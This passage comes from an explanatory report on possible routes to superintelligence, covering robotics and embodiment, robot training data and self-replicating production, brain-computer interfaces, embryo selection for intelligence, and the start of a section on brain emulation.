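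So far, AI has mostly been helping quantum computing, rather than benefiting from it. *When AI meets quantum information* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) calls the relationship "asymmetric" because AI already helps researchers design and control quantum devices, while the benefits of quantum computing for AI are still being investigated. Google's AlphaQubit, for example, uses a neural network to work out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer, and its second version can process the measurements in under a microsecond. Gundlach and colleagues expect that, without a breakthrough, quantum computers will have no meaningful effect on deep learning for another decade or two. AI might shorten that wait by finding better error-correcting codes or new quantum algorithms, but it would then already be doing advanced research without quantum hardware.

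## Does AI need robots to become superintelligent?

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, far more respondents chose AI with a body than chose robotics. Part of the gap may come from what people have in mind when they link robots with intelligence. They could mean any of these claims:

- AI can't be intelligent without a body.
- Robots supply training data that text can't.
- A superintelligence would need robots to change the physical world.

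Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a chip engineer might think a program could reason well without a body and still want robots to build the factories.

### Does intelligence need a body?

In a 1948 report, Alan Turing imagined a machine with cameras and wheels that would learn by roaming the countryside. He thought this was probably a sure way to produce a thinking machine, but far too slow. He proposed starting instead with a "brain" that had almost no body, and suggested games, languages, cryptography and mathematics as subjects for it. He had doubts about languages, which seemed to him to depend too much on senses and movement.

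Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, became the best-known advocate of embodiment. Around 1990 he argued that a program's symbols have no meaning unless sensors and motors connect them to the world. He also noted that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that see and move well, and very little time after that to produce language and reasoning. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can perceive and act.

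Hans Moravec, another roboticist, observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He too gave an evolutionary explanation, that sight and movement feel easy to people because evolution has refined them for so long, while abstract thought is new and so feels hard.

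If reasoning is easier than perception and movement, though, a machine might manage it without solving those first, and this is roughly what has happened. Models without bodies now do research-level mathematics. They have also learned dozens of languages, the subject Turing thought least suitable. So the strong claim that an AI needs its own body looks false.

The models learned from text written by people with bodies, as a defender of embodiment can point out. This shows that the knowledge had to come from somebody's experience, but it is a reason to build robots only if the text leaves out something important.

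Putting a general model in charge of a body is a better test than mathematics of whether AI needs robots to become superintelligent. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR challenge, programs do household tasks in a simulated home. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry whose developers trained their own robot model but gave 14 of the tasks to an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model. The agent could solve some tasks that their own model couldn't.

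However, general models are slow. 虎嗅网 reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on another robot benchmark but took 18.56 seconds for each decision. A cup that slides off a metre-high table hits the floor in less than half a second. The fast version of Nvidia's specialised robot model GR00T 2 needs about 0.12 seconds.

Under this claim, robotics complements the core method but is not part of it. However, if "virtually all domains of interest" in the definition of superintelligence includes plumbing and surgery, a superintelligence has to be able to control robots well, though it could learn to do so after surpassing people at everything else.

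### What a child sees and what a model reads

Yann LeCun, who thinks text conveys too little about the physical world, has a well-known argument about quantities of data. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records one version of it:

1. A large language model trains on about 10^13 tokens. At two bytes each, that is 2 × 10^13 bytes.
2. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, and each carries perhaps 10 bytes a second.
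3. Multiplying 16,000 hours by 3,600 seconds, 2 million fibres and 10 bytes gives 1.2 × 10^15 bytes, more than 50 times as much as the model read.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* describes a version in which the child and all the text on the internet are about equal, at 10^14 bytes each. The child's total falls to that level if each fibre carries one byte per second instead of ten. If the largest training sets now hold around 60 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, the model has twice as much data as the child. If we count only language, the model is far ahead, as Frank (2023) notes.

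Bytes are a poor measure of useful information. By this method of counting, the optic nerve carries as many bytes during an hour of staring at a blank wall as during an hour in a busy kitchen. The sentence "The pan is still hot" takes up 20 bytes, while a video of the pan may take up millions without showing that it is hot. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but thinks the redundancy helps, because a model learns by predicting one part of its data from another, such as the end of a cup's fall from the beginning. But then the value lies in the patterns, and we can't learn from a byte count how many patterns there are or whether the model has already learned them.

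People who are blind from birth receive almost none of LeCun's 10^15 bytes, yet they reason as well as anyone else. They do have touch, hearing and the ability to move things and notice what happens, which LeCun's calculation leaves out. Measuring how much a robot improves with more data would be more useful, and researchers have started to do this.

### How robot models turn images into movements

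A vision-language-action model is a neural network that receives camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Many are built on a language model that can already process images. π0.7, from the American company Physical Intelligence, joins a language model of 4 billion weights to an "action expert" of 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Such a model works roughly like this:

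1. The network cuts each camera image into patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers, much like the lists that represent words. It converts an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into tokens as usual.
2. Attention brings the two together, so that the processing of "cup" can draw on the patches that show the cup.
3. The action expert starts from random numbers and adjusts them over several passes until they describe a plausible movement. For a robot with 14 joints, this might be 50 positions per joint over the next second, or 700 numbers.
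4. The robot carries out part of the movement, takes new pictures, and the process starts again.

The training data come mostly from demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the images and the movements. Training then adjusts the network's weights until its output resembles what the person did.

Some robots divide the work between networks that run at different speeds. Figure's *Helix* describes a slow network that interprets the scene and a fast one that sends movement commands 200 times a second. A later version adds a third network for balance and posture, which sends commands 1,000 times a second. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, this third network has only 10 million weights and was trained in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, using over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion.

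GR00T 2, which Nvidia announced in November 2026, is a world action model. It predicts the next camera images as well as the next movements. This lets it learn from ordinary video of people, which shows what happens when a hand turns a lid but contains no motor commands.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes and factories

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, ran the most ambitious home test of 2026. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of their trials in 30 homes they had never entered before. A version of the robots' AI model that hadn't first trained on Figure's large collection of human video completed 9%.

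腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese account of the test, reports that the robots had never seen the homes, toys, towels or bedding but had practised the same three tasks elsewhere: tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. Scoring was strict, as a robot had to put away every toy and one safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. The two versions had the same design and the same task data, so the jump from 9% to 56% is good evidence that human video helps. It is much weaker evidence of general ability, and 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry deny the model generalises at all.

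Nvidia tested GR00T 2 on more tasks. Docca (2026) writes in *Practice Makes Precise* that it completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without a demonstration of the task. Its average success rate was 40%, according to 虎嗅网. The rate rose to 71% after one demonstration of each task and 95% after five, which took less than three minutes of data per task. A person who has watched somebody do a job once usually succeeds more than 71% of the time, but robots needed far more practice only a few years ago.

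Surroundings change less in factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest robot model in November 2026. The model controlled a humanoid robot that sorted metal brackets on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, while a second model tracked the overall job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that this was a proof of concept and that Google hasn't disclosed the number of trials or the robot's speed. If the robot handled one bracket a minute, a 4% failure rate would mean about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift.

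In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) predicts that today's humanoids won't become dexterous, even with more video and however much money companies spend on training them. Part of his argument is that the human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch (Fortune, 2025), and a camera records nothing of what they sense. Scientific American quotes his forecast that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. By contrast, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that capable humanoids were a few years away.

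Results from 2026 make Brooks's forecast look too pessimistic, at least for simple jobs. GR00T 2, with a reasoning model planning and checking the steps, assembled each of three toys correctly 97 or 98 times out of 100. But his point about touch may hold for delicate work. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) observes that most research on scaling in robotics has aimed at handling more kinds of objects and places, and that nobody knows how well more data improves precision.

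### How much robot data is there?

There is very little data for training robots compared with text. The table converts hours into tokens at 30 tokens a second, the rate Villalobos and colleagues used for video. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) gives the figure for Dyna-2, a robot model trained on human video, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the figure for the company Generalist AI.

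| Data | Hours | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled robots, for GR00T 2 | 23,500 | 2.5 billion |
| Physical handling of objects, for Generalist AI's models | 270,000 | 29 billion |
| Human video, for GR00T 2 | 403,000 | 44 billion |
| Human video, for Dyna-2 | 1,000,000 | 108 billion |
| Text, for the largest language models (estimate) | | 60 trillion |

By this count, there is more than 500 times as much text as video in even the largest of these collections. Measured in bytes, as in LeCun's original comparison, the same million hours of video would be about 300 times larger than the text. A million hours is also about as long as sixty four-year-olds have been awake in total, yet robots still struggle to put toys in a basket, which is another reason to distrust comparisons of raw volume.

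More data has helped robot models so far. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) trained versions of one model on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of data, and success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 17.1% to 22.6%, 27.3% and 44.1%. Each tenfold increase in data added about 13.5 percentage points on average, or about 22 at the rate of the last step. If either rate continued, reaching 90% success would take roughly 4 million to 75 million hours of data. The experiment didn't hold compute fixed, so some of the gain may have come from longer training.

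Other studies also found that robots improve with more training data. *EgoScale* (2026) found that real robots improved steadily as human video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) found that success in unfamiliar conditions rose in proportion to the logarithm of the hours of robot data, though this was based on only five data points between 200 and 3,000 hours. *Physical AI* warns that controlled studies are still rare. It also describes Generalist AI's finding that models with about a billion weights stopped improving as data grew, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving.

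Collecting tens of millions of hours of data now seems feasible. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that people around the world upload 30 minutes of video to its app every second, or about 16 million hours a year before filtering. People with cameras, rather than robots, record most of this data. Robot recordings made up only about 5% of the hours used to train GR00T 2, although a robot still needs some of them to learn how its own body moves.

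Robotics and video are inputs for an AI that has to act in the physical world, but there is much less reason to think they are necessary for reasoning. The transfer has mostly gone from language models to robots, as with π0.7 and the BEHAVIOR entry, and none of these studies tested whether robot data makes a model better at science or mathematics. Figure's newest model started from random weights instead of a language model, so robots may come to depend less on text, but that wouldn't show that text models need robots.

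### Which parts of AI progress are physical?

Writing a better training program requires no physical labor, but it does require chips and electricity, and much of the work of supplying them is physical. People mine copper, pour concrete, wire substations, install servers and repair the machines in chip factories. Machines already carry silicon wafers between steps inside those factories, so new robots would probably help more on building sites, where the work changes from day to day.

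Laboratory experiments also require physical work, and some take a fixed amount of time. If cells divide once a day, growing a million from one takes 20 days. Robots could run a thousand such experiments at once, but they couldn't make any of them finish sooner.

None of this requires robots if people are willing to do the work. A superintelligence could hire people and tell them what to do through a phone or a headset. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) calls this stage AI-directed human labour and estimates that it could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of 2 from more productive workers, 3 from better-run organisations and 2 from more people doing manual work. These are rough guesses, and the threefold gain from better organisation is especially hard to check, but even a fivefold increase in output would be an enormous change.

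### Robots that build robots

Human labour can't grow quickly, because a new worker takes about twenty years to grow up. Robots could in principle build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations that robots need. If a million robots could duplicate themselves and their equipment every year, there would be a billion after ten years. If they could do it every week, there would be a billion after ten weeks. The robots would also have to last long enough to replace themselves, since their number would shrink if each one took six years to produce its replacement and wore out after five.

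Estimates of the doubling time range from days to about a year. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government data on what industries buy from one another to estimate that a fully automated economy could reproduce itself in roughly a year, compared with a few decades today. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses a case for doubling every week, and Davidson and Hadshar think physical labour could eventually double in days. The one-year estimate is the most credible because it starts from data about existing industries, though people still do the work in those industries. The shorter estimates depend on technology that nobody has built, such as nanotechnology.

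Robot production today is far from any of this. In the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base and mostly for research and marketing. Production of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, was about 570,000 and was doubling only every eight years.

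Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots became useful enough for demand to explode at the end of 2027. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 a year. They conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Ten million is about 0.3% of the world's workforce. They assume that people run the expansion and mostly ignore help from the robots themselves, so their estimate fits the start of an industrial explosion better than its later stages.

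Brooks objects that working machines can't improve the way chips did. Engineers kept shrinking transistors, but a robot that lifts a box has to be strong enough to lift it. In a talk quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he allows that machines might be four times larger than necessary, so shrinking them might eventually make them four times cheaper. At the recent pace, AI chips get four times cheaper in about three and a half years. But machines can also get cheaper without shrinking. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese companies sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than the American firm Boston Dynamics does. And the number of robots can double even if they stop getting cheaper, as long as each one produces more than it costs to replace.

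The more serious objections concern the resources and supply chains that robots depend on. Each doubling needs twice as much metal, energy and land, and the slowest part of the supply chain limits how fast growth can go. Trammell's point about steps that have to happen in order applies here too.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion and to proceed more slowly. In their account, robots mainly complement an AI that is already very capable. Robots would matter for reaching superintelligence only if better software alone weren't enough and progress had to wait for more chips and power stations. Robots that could build those faster would then be valuable, but they would have to become reliable well before AI surpassed people at everything else.

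## Could brain implants or genetic selection make humans superintelligent?

Some people hope to reach superintelligence by improving humans instead of building intelligent machines. A brain-computer interface (BCI) might give its user a better memory or a faster connection to an AI system, and embryo selection might produce children who learn faster. Either would have to produce very large gains before AI made those gains irrelevant.

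### How an implant turns brain signals into words

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode inside the brain can pick up the spikes of individual nearby neurons. An electrode on the brain's surface picks up the combined activity of thousands of neurons. One on the scalp gets a much weaker, more blurred signal because the skull is in the way.

The best-documented speech implant belongs to Casey Harrell, an American with ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how he used it over nearly two years. Surgeons placed four grids of 64 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. The system works like this:

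1. Harrell tries to speak, and the electrodes record the activity of the neurons around them.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how likely it is that he is attempting each of the sounds of English.
3. A language model combines these estimates with its knowledge of which words tend to follow one another, and picks the likeliest sequence from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. If the sounds fit "bear" and "pear" equally well, the words "I ate a" settle the matter.
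4. A screen shows the words, and the computer can read them out in a copy of Harrell's former voice.

The system decodes attempted mouth movements, so it doesn't read thoughts in general. It also has to be trained on each user's signals. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, which covers the start of the same trial, reports 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary after half an hour of training. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, accuracy was 90.2% on the second day and later rose to 97.5%.

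To write to the brain, an electrode passes a small current into the tissue, which makes nearby neurons fire. More than a million people have a cochlear implant, which restores some hearing this way. It works because each place along the inner ear corresponds to a pitch, so the device only has to stimulate the right place. Nobody knows of a comparable map for facts or vocabulary, and a single electrode usually activates many neurons, including ones unrelated to the message.

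### What implants could do by late 2026

In 2023, a team at Stanford University decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute but got nearly a quarter of the words wrong. Harrell's system is slower and much more accurate. The table compares Harrell's system with a Mandarin system that uses two implants, one of which reads the signals behind the language's tones (Inside BCI, *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech*, 2026).

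| Test | Speed per minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English, trying to speak aloud, prompted sentences | 31 words | Over 99% of words |
| English, mouthing silently, prompted sentences | 50 words | 96.5% of words |
| English, everyday use at home | 56 words | 53% of sentences entirely right at first |
| Mandarin, trying to speak | About 80 characters | Over 95% |
| Mandarin, silent speech | About 110 characters | Over 90% |

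The home figure of 53% perfect sentences looks surprisingly low. Harrell's sentences averaged 10.7 words. If errors occurred independently from word to word, about 90% of such sentences would be perfect at 99% word accuracy, and 68% at 96.5%. He corrected another 13% of the home sentences himself and rated 26% mostly correct. Card and colleagues found that fatigue, topic and sentence length all affected accuracy, and most of the home sentences came before an improved decoder was introduced late in the study.

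For Harrell, the implant is still a huge improvement. He used it for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job while paralysed. But a presenter speaks at about 160 words a minute, and each of these systems has a single user. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) adds that the researchers have to test the implant in more people and make it smaller and more durable.

Few people have such implants. Hong Bo, chief scientist at Lingang Laboratory in Shanghai, estimated in November 2026 that about 120 people in China had carried one for more than a month (澎湃新闻, *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年*, 2026). One company, StairMed, accounted for 42 of them. China approved an implant for sale in March, and doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for it by November. In the United States, Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, has implanted its device in more than 30 people and has permission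 to begin a pivotal trial, whose results could support an application to sell the device (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Paradromics, a competitor, announced in September that its first user had talked to her grandchildren by phone. The Chinese and Neuralink figures total at least 150 people, nearly all of them seriously ill or paralysed.

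No trial has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more intelligent. The nearest thing to evidence is a 2018 study by Robert Hampson and colleagues of a small group of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The researchers recorded the firing patterns that occurred when each patient successfully memorised a picture, then stimulated the brain with similar patterns during new attempts. Recall improved by about 35% over the patients' earlier scores. That is impressive, but improving a damaged memory on a simple test is a long way from improving reasoning in someone whose memory already works.

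### The argument for merging with machines

Musk founded Neuralink for more than medical purposes. He thinks people have a "bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow for communicating with a computer, and he wants an interface fast enough for humans to live in symbiosis with AI. In *The Merge*, Vance describes Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who moves a cursor by thought, and reports that Musk sees such implants as leading to a future where humans and machines become one. In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil expects tiny robots to connect people's brains to the cloud in the 2030s and human intelligence to expand a millionfold by 2045.

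The argument for connecting brains to AI has some merit. If an AI system works a thousand times faster than its user, the user can't follow what it is doing, let alone correct it. With a good enough connection, the AI might act more like an extra layer of the user's own brain than a separate machine. People would then become more capable whenever AI did.

Bostrom raised three objections to brain implants in his 2014 book. First, surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, and healthy people have little reason to accept them when a computer on a desk offers most of the same benefits. Second, people already have a very fast input. By his figure, the eye can send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and a large region of cortex specialises in making sense of them. Third, more data would do little good, because the limit is how quickly the brain can extract meaning from it. Removing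 that limit would mean upgrading almost the whole brain, and he equated a whole-brain prosthesis with artificial general intelligence.

The objection about surgery still stands, though it may weaken as devices improve. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) reviewed the published evidence and found that studies are small, sometimes share patients, rarely follow people for long, and count complications differently. Tu concludes that no type of implant should yet be treated as generally safe. A paralysed person may reasonably accept that uncertainty to speak again, but someone who can already type has much less to gain.

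### Do people really run at 10 bits a second?

The third objection now has numbers behind it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. They count only differences that matter to the task, so it makes no difference how hard a typist hits a key. For a fast typist, the calculation goes like this:

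1. At 120 words a minute and five characters a word, the typist produces 10 characters a second.
2. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. After "th", for instance, an "e" is hardly a surprise.
3. Ten characters a second at one bit each is 10 bits a second.

Slow fingers don't seem to be why people process information so slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds with hardly any movement, which works out to 11.8 bits a second. A champion at memorising shuffled cards reached 17.7 bits a second. The senses take in around a billion bits a second, and nobody knows why people process so little of this.

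The same method puts Harrell's 56 words a minute at 4.7 bits a second, about half the typist's rate. Zheng and Meister predict that even a perfect implant would let Musk communicate at only about 10 bits a second, and suggest he could just use a telephone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering" may be able to get past this limit.

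The figure of 10 bits a second is a rough average. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects. It gives 39 for speech in 17 languages but 13 for listening to English, largely because the two estimates allow for different amounts of predictability. Even 50 is far below a billion, so the exact number matters little here.

Critics object more convincingly to what the estimate leaves out. In The New York Times (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei argued that it would be much higher if it included the unconscious signals that keep people upright and moving. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* calculates that describing the body's posture alone takes about 465 bits a second. Angle runs Paradromics, which promotes its implants on how much data they carry, and the company's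 *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* also questions whether 10 bits a second captures everything that matters. The critics have a point about prosthetic limbs, which need many signals to move smoothly, but Musk isn't trying to speed up people's balance.

All the measurements also come from people using their bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought in the brain. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that the size of any such stream is an open question but expects strong diminishing returns from adding electrodes. More electrodes give a computer more signals to predict from, which makes decoding faster and more accurate up to a point, but the user still needs time to decide what to say. A decoder that reads deeper into the brain will also pick up words the user considered and rejected, so the user has to spend time confirming which words are part of the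 message.

A person can still accomplish a lot at a low rate. "Book the usual flight" carries perhaps 20 bits, and an AI assistant can turn it into an hour of work. AI already increases what people can do with 10 bits a second, without surgery, but it doesn't make them as fast as the machine. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 400 bits a second by the measure used for the typist, and a company can run thousands of copies.

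Writing skills into the brain, as in films where a character downloads a martial art, faces a different obstacle, which Jiang illustrates with the piano. A pianist's skill depends on the shape of their hands, the strength of their muscles and years of correcting mistakes by ear. Copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else would work only if all of that matched. Stimulation might help someone learn faster from practice, but it wouldn't replace the practice. Jiang doesn't address purely factual knowledge, where the case is less clear, though people can already look facts up.

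### Interfaces that need no surgery

A safe interface that doesn't require surgery would remove Bostrom's first objection, and far more people could use it. But so far, such devices are either slow or impractical. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a headband that reads electrical signals from the forehead. The headband conveyed less than half a bit per second, compared with about 5 bits per second for an ordinary mouse.

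Decoding typed text from brain activity recorded outside the head works better with expensive equipment. In *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 35 healthy volunteers as they typed sentences they had just memorised. The decoder got 65% of characters wrong using scalp electrodes and 29% wrong using magnetic recordings (18% for the best participant), but the magnetic scanner fills a shielded room. The decoder also gave the volunteers no extra speed, because they were already typing.

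One non-surgical system appears to reach the human limit, but its rate depends on how the information in each choice is counted. *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces (2025)* reports tests on 15 people with up to 256 scalp electrodes. Each person looked at one of many flickering targets on a screen, and a computer recognised the target from the matching rhythm in the visual cortex. The best participant reached 586 bits a minute, or nearly 10 a second. This figure counts each choice among 160 targets as 7.3 bits, so it amounts to about 80 choices a minute. If each choice were a letter of ordinary English, the rate would be only 1.3 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's method. An eye-tracking camera could also identify the target.

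The most ambitious approach uses ultrasound. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Merge Labs, which announced about $250 million of funding in January 2026, part of it from OpenAI. The company wants to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to use ultrasound to carry signals into and out of the brain. Ultrasound can already detect brain activity indirectly, because blood flow increases where neurons are active. In 2021, a team at the California Institute of Technology that included two future founders of Merge used ultrasound to predict whether a monkey was about to look left or right, and was correct about 78% of the time.

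The interface in that experiment was slow, because a left-or-right answer carries at most one bit of information and blood flow takes a second or more to respond. The researchers also had to remove a small piece of each monkey's skull, since bone absorbs and distorts ultrasound. Molecules that respond directly to a neuron's activity could be much faster, but getting them into human brain cells would probably require some form of gene therapy, which has its own risks. Even if Merge Labs solved all of these problems, its interface would be a safer way to reach the brain but wouldn't make the brain itself any faster.

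### Could brain recordings make AI smarter?

Connecting brains to computers could also help AI by supplying it with training data. Donoso (2026) points out in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that text contains only what people chose to express. A record of a chess game, for example, lists the moves played, but not the ones a player nearly made or how confident the player felt. Brain recordings might capture some of that. Donoso works at a neurotechnology company and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

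The January 2026 proposal has two parts. Developers already train assistants on people's ratings of answers, and "reinforcement learning from human brain" would add brain signals of how much the raters valued each answer or how sure they were. "Chain of thought from human brain" would use brain recordings of people working through problems to guide a model's reasoning. Because recordings are expensive, Donoso would use them only for the steps where they might help most, and ordinary data for everything else.

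Earlier experiments support only much simpler versions of the method. Brain scans have improved a program's ability to recognise objects in pictures. Scalp electrodes can detect the brain's response when a person sees a robot make a mistake, and robots have learned from that signal instead of a button press. In a well-known 2017 study, Concetto Spampinato and colleagues used scalp recordings from people looking at pictures to train an image classifier, but they had shown all the pictures of each kind together. Ren Li, Jeffrey Siskind and colleagues later found that the program decoding the recordings had learned to recognise when they were made, and that its accuracy fell to about chance when the pictures came in random order. Donoso acknowledges that hardly anyone has tried the method on planning or abstract reasoning.

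Another difficulty is the small amount of data. Harrell produced nearly 2 million words through his implant in under two years. A thousand people doing the same would produce about 2.5 billion tokens, while the largest language models probably train on around 60 trillion. Brain data would have to be thousands of times more informative per word to matter as much as text, and recordings are noisy and differ from person to person. The recordings also come from human brains, so they offer little help in surpassing human experts, as is true of text those experts write.

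### How much could embryo selection raise intelligence?

Genetic selection changes which brain develops, so nothing has to be connected to an adult brain. In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and can take a few cells from each embryo to read its DNA. A computer then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo by adding up the small estimated effects of many thousands of genetic variants. The parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

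Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 how much selecting among a couple's embryos could raise IQ. They assumed that the embryos' genetic differences relevant to IQ follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and that scientists could predict them almost perfectly. On average, the best of ten embryos would then be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 12 points. The best of a hundred would be 2.51 standard deviations above it, a gain of about 19 points.

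Current predictors are much weaker. A standard deviation of 7.5 points corresponds to a genetic score that explains half of the variation in IQ, but published scores explain at most about a tenth. The gain is proportional to the square root of the share of variation explained, so it shrinks by a factor of about 2.2.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain estimated by Shulman and Bostrom | Gain if the score explains 10% of variation |
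|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 IQ points | 1.9 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 10.9 |

Even the estimates in the right-hand column are optimistic. One round of IVF usually yields only a handful of usable embryos, and many don't lead to a birth. Scores also predict differences between siblings less well, because they partly reflect the advantage of growing up with educated parents, which siblings share. In a 2022 study of educational attainment in 3 million people, Aysu Okbay and colleagues found that adjusting for this roughly halved a score's effect. Most of the data come from people of European descent, so predictions for everyone else are worse. In 2019, Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues put the realistic gain at about 2.5 IQ points, though some companies now advertise six or more.

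A gain of a few IQ points makes little difference to one child, but across a population it would produce more exceptional people. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If everyone's score rose by three points, about one in 390 would, and if it rose by 11.5 points, one in 78 would. Widespread selection could therefore produce many more top scientists, but they would resemble today's top scientists, whom nobody calls superintelligent.

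Larger gains would require repeated selection. Shulman and Bostrom considered growing eggs and sperm from the stem cells of a selected embryo, combining them into new embryos, and selecting again, all in a laboratory. They thought choosing the best of ten embryos might raise IQ by up to 65 points after five rounds and up to 130 after ten. By 2025, biologists had produced working eggs from stem cells in mice but not in humans.

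The physicist Stephen Hsu, who co-founded an embryo-testing company, has argued that the ceiling is far higher. If 10,000 variants each have an even, independent chance of being favourable, a typical person has about 5,000 favourable ones, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average, while the cleverest person alive is perhaps six. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the effects keep adding up far outside the observed range. A variant that helps slightly in an ordinary brain might do nothing, or cause harm, when combined with thousands of others. IQ only ranks people against one another, so a score of 1,000 has no clear meaning.

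Time is the larger problem. A child conceived at the end of 2026 would turn 25 in 2052, and repeated selection would have to wait for techniques that don't yet exist. Bostrom still found genetic selection attractive. He wrote in The Conversation that enhanced humans could never keep up with machines, because computer hardware has much higher limits than any brain, but that it would be better if more competent people oversaw the arrival of machine intelligence. That argument depends on AI taking several decades, long enough for the children to grow up.

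### The ethical dispute

Supporters of embryo selection say that parents already try to give their children advantages, through schools and good food, and that choosing among embryos harms nobody. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that parents have a moral reason to choose the child likely to have the best life. Opponents worry that the rich would buy a lasting advantage, that selection would express contempt for disabled people, and that it would revive eugenics, the movement that led governments to sterilise people they considered unfit. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects that it would teach parents to treat children as products instead of accepting them as they are. Supporters propose public funding to address inequality, and they distinguish a parent's free choice from state coercion. Critics reply that the choice is hardly free once everyone else's children have the advantage.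 Britain permits embryo testing only for serious medical conditions, while the United States has no such federal restriction.

Implants raise more questions about control than genetic selection does, and fewer about future generations. A device that can decode unspoken words could reveal things its user meant to keep private, which is why Harrell's system has a mode that stops recording. Users also depend on the manufacturer. Zheng and Meister point out that the main makers of retinal implants went out of business and left patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Losing the manufacturer's support would be even worse for someone who relied on an implant to think.

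## Could a brain be copied or imitated in hardware?

Engineers could try to copy a living brain into a computer, or build hardware that works more like a brain. A faithful copy would be no cleverer than the original, but it could outdo a person by running faster, which is Vinge's weak form of superintelligence, or by working alongside many copies of itself.

### Scan, translate, simulate

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divided the job of copying a brain into three steps:

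1. Scan the tissue. With present methods, researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices a few dozen nanometres thick, and photograph them in enough detail to show the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. This destroys the brain.
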